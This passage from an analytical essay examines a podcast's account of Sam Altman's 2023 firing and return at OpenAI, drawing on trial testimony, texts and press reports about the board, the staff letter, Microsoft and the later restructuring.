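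Their reply is fair within limits, but a concern can contribute to a decision without having "necessitated" it. Their own experience of Altman is relevant to whether he should run OpenAI now. It is weaker evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, because a chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candour and then reinstated has good reason to be candid with the next board.

### The missing report

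WilmerHale's full findings have never been published, and by 2026 the review had become part of the dispute. According to Zvi's account of the New Yorker investigation, Farrow and Marantz described the inquiry as focused on narrow questions of possible criminality. Many current and former employees told them they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Some board members said continuing questions about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation".

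OpenAI had described a broader review in its 2024 summary, saying that WilmerHale examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, along with others the firm identified itself. The summary is too short to show how thorough the firm was. It also does not mention the GPT-4 approvals or the test in India, so outsiders cannot tell what the firm thought of either.

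Altman told the New Yorker he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the situation told the magazine this was "an absolute, outright lie".

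## How Altman got his job back

OpenAI's directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out when they agreed to take him back. They relented because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, and because Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, had joined the staff in that threat. The final episode gets these main facts right, but testimony and text messages that have come out since show more bargaining and better-organised pressure than the reporters described in January 2024.

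### Silence and powerful friends

According to The Wall Street Journal, the directors had not realised how hard it would be to keep Altman fired. His allies wanted to return everything to how it was before noon on Friday. Hagey thinks they believed they could do it because the board was so quiet, which left billionaires to do most of the talking. Jin suggests a motive for their efforts, which is that Altman was one of the best-connected executives in Silicon Valley and access to him opened doors in business, government and the media.

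Vinod Khosla is the podcast's example of such an ally. He texted Altman his support as soon as he heard the news, and he tells Linebaugh that the only question was how Altman would come back. Linebaugh mentions that Khosla had $50 million in OpenAI, so he was protecting an investment as well as a friend. Two of his points don't depend on that investment. He didn't believe the directors could remove Altman unless there were facts he hadn't heard, and he says even a board struggles to impose its will on a team that backs its leader. He was speaking after Altman had won, when this was easier to say.

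On the Sunday, the board issued a second statement saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, as Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The board still gave no examples. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Platformer judged that statements like his "all but" exonerated Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not get specifics from the directors either. He testified that he suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

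Altman, by contrast, flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, according to New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, and his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard secondhand reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice).

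Altman remembers being less set on returning. Fortune (2025) reported that his first thought was to start another AI company, and that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the investor Ron Conway helped talk him out of it. Brockman describes how a backup company called "Phoenix" took shape at Altman's house the morning after the firing in The Knowledge Project's interview *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), released on 22 April.

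The final episode does not mention Phoenix, which shows that the threat to rebuild OpenAI elsewhere dates to Saturday, before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Altman's side was working on his return and on a replacement company at the same time, and the plan for a replacement company made his return more likely.

### The frozen share sale

Hagey says the staff supported Altman because they found him inspiring, enjoyed the work, and thought they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. They also had a financial reason, because the firing had stopped a tender offer that was about to make them rich. Employees could have sold their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion.

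On the podcast, the freeze on the investment firm Thrive's planned investment in OpenAI sounds like a side effect of the crisis, but the New Yorker text excerpted on Readwise makes it sound more like leverage. According to that text, Thrive put the investment on hold within hours of the firing and suggested that the deal would go through, and employees would get their payouts, only if Altman returned. If that is right, Thrive gave every employee with shares to sell a financial reason to want him back.

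Nobody can say how many employees would have supported Altman without the money at stake. OpenAI told the podcast that the team's support showed he was an effective chief executive, and employees may have both admired him and wanted the money. The sums were large enough to matter. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that one employee, Joshua Achiam, confirmed in court that his stake was worth more than $10 million. By then, though, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, more than nine times its valuation in the tender offer.

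### Negotiations, then Emmett Shear

Linebaugh says that on Sunday the board was "forging ahead to a future without Altman". Text messages shown at the trial complicate this account. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 of them between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. In another, he asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

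Chesky has also said that the board led Altman to expect reinstatement before it appointed Shear. Both accounts come from Altman's side, but Altman sent his texts that night to someone in touch with the directors. At least one director was probably looking for a compromise until shortly before the board hired Shear. The talks were unfriendly. According to the New Yorker, the directors pressed Altman on a call to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied that he couldn't change his personality.

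The directors also discussed a much more drastic option that Saturday or Sunday, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*: a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. The final episode omits this too, so listeners don't learn that the independent directors were looking for a way to run OpenAI without Altman, or that Sutskever disliked the proposed merger.

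Instead they chose Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who had no deep expertise in AI. Murati texted Altman that Shear was a "rando twitch guy". That evening Shear and Sutskever went to OpenAI's headquarters for a staff meeting, and employees answered the announcement on Slack with middle-finger emojis, in what Seetharaman calls a mutiny.

Shear was the company's third chief executive in three days, and removing Murati made things worse. The texts indicate that Murati had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew, which may explain why the directors hurried to replace her. Employees then cited her removal in their letter as a further charge against the directors. Toner testified that Murati wanted to know how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." In Toner's account, Murati never understood how much her own support could have done to legitimise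 the firing.

The staff did not accept Shear as their leader, but he seems to have helped end the crisis. In a message OpenAI published after the settlement, Altman thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching it.

### Microsoft's offer and the employee letter

Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman, and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. This strengthened the employees' threat to resign, because they had somewhere to go. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them all.

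Nadella told the jury he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. He said a mass exit would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft" (The American Bazaar). Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI over three investments, so hiring its staff was a fallback. Altman later thanked Microsoft for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

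Nadella has denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. That may be literally true, but by Altman's account, Nadella helped turn down D'Angelo's compromise and drafted a public statement with Altman. He acted more as Altman's negotiating partner than as a worried investor with no part in the talks.

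In a letter, employees threatened to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati's name came first among the signatures, which initially numbered about 500. By OpenAI's count, more than 95 percent of the 770 employees eventually signed, while Field put the total at more than 750 people.

The final episode presents the letter as the staff's own revolt. That is partly true, but Altman was involved in the timing, because he asked Murati during their exchange whether they should send it yet. The New Yorker also reports that people who hesitated to sign got imploring calls and messages from colleagues. Signing the letter on Monday therefore doesn't prove that an employee would have resigned two days later. Because Altman came back, the signers never had to decide whether to resign, and he later said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

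### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever's reversal is the most personal part of the podcast's account. Employees bombarded him with messages asking why he had done it. Late Sunday night, Brockman's wife, Anna, approached him in OpenAI's lobby, crying, and begged him to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding in the company's offices. By the next day he had signed the letter and tweeted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

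Sutskever's own explanation is less emotional. He told the jury he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports. He also disagreed with Toner's remark that the company's destruction could fit its mission, saying in his deposition that his answer in the circumstances was "definitely" no. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the firing.

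He also had money at stake. In the deposition, he said he had not worried that Saturday about losing his shares, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. In May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The fear he describes and the financial interest he denies acting on would have led him to the same choice, so we can't tell from his testimony how much each one influenced him.

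Hagey says Sutskever's defection took the last air out of the board's "PR balloon", and a text from that morning supports her. On Sunday night Murati had told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When Scott asked if it was for real this time, she replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

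The independent directors still controlled the board after Sutskever signed the letter. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were a majority. They held out for more than a day after he switched sides, but they had lost the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI and could defend the firing to its staff.

### The settlement

On Tuesday evening, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board, according to the statement reproduced in Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The board's two newcomers were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary (Fortune, 2023). Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats.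 Altman said he was discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI, and Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer.

Linebaugh also lists a non-voting board seat for Microsoft and an independent review of the firing. OpenAI called Microsoft's role "non-voting observer", which is less than a directorship. Microsoft also had some informal influence. In a group text that November, Nadella, Scott, Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft discussed possible directors, and Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud (GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*).

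Asked who won, Hagey says Altman did, because he "unfired himself". That is fair as far as the job goes, but his allies failed to get the complete reversal of Friday's decisions that they wanted. Altman came back without his board seat and faced an investigation, and one of the directors who had fired him was still on the board.

### Did money beat the board, or did the board beat itself?

Hagey ends the series by saying that rich backers get their way whatever rules a company adopts, and that power "seeps through."

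The directors could dismiss Altman, and no investor could overrule them. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Investors complained from Friday onwards, but the board still appointed Shear on Sunday. It gave way only after the staff threatened to leave, because it could not make 770 people work at OpenAI and would have had little left to govern without them.

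A good rival explanation is that the directors lost because they prepared badly and then said too little. They hadn't secured Murati's support before naming her interim chief executive, they misjudged the staff, and they could not give even their largest investor a reason for the firing. Sutskever has called the process rushed. Platformer's Casey Newton wrote that Monday that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story, but he doubted that the board could have beaten such a popular leader even if it had communicated well.

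Newton's doubt looks stronger now than it did then. Murati and Sutskever had supplied and compiled much of the evidence behind the complaints, yet both signed the letter. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. More openness might have won over some employees and perhaps made Nadella more cautious, but knowing the details did not keep Murati and Sutskever on the board's side. Better preparation would probably have helped the board more than better publicity, especially if it had settled on a successor the staff would accept.

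Money mattered mostly because it made it easier for people to leave and gave them more to lose if they accepted the firing. This supports the view that a charity will struggle to control a company that needs constant outside capital and pays its staff in shares, which is a weaker claim than Hagey's. One crisis at one company, whose board made avoidable mistakes, cannot show that every structure would fail.

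Events since the podcast have mostly supported Hagey's view. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked two state attorneys general to stop a restructuring that they said would free the company from the charity's control, as Goldman (2025) reported. OpenAI restructured that October, leaving the charity in place with a 26 percent stake. Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft now holds a larger stake than the charity, and the deal removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. The charity still governs the business, but all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's lawyer countered at the trial that the charity's stake is worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer what part of its mission it could not afford, to which Schizer answered that the charity could have had more.
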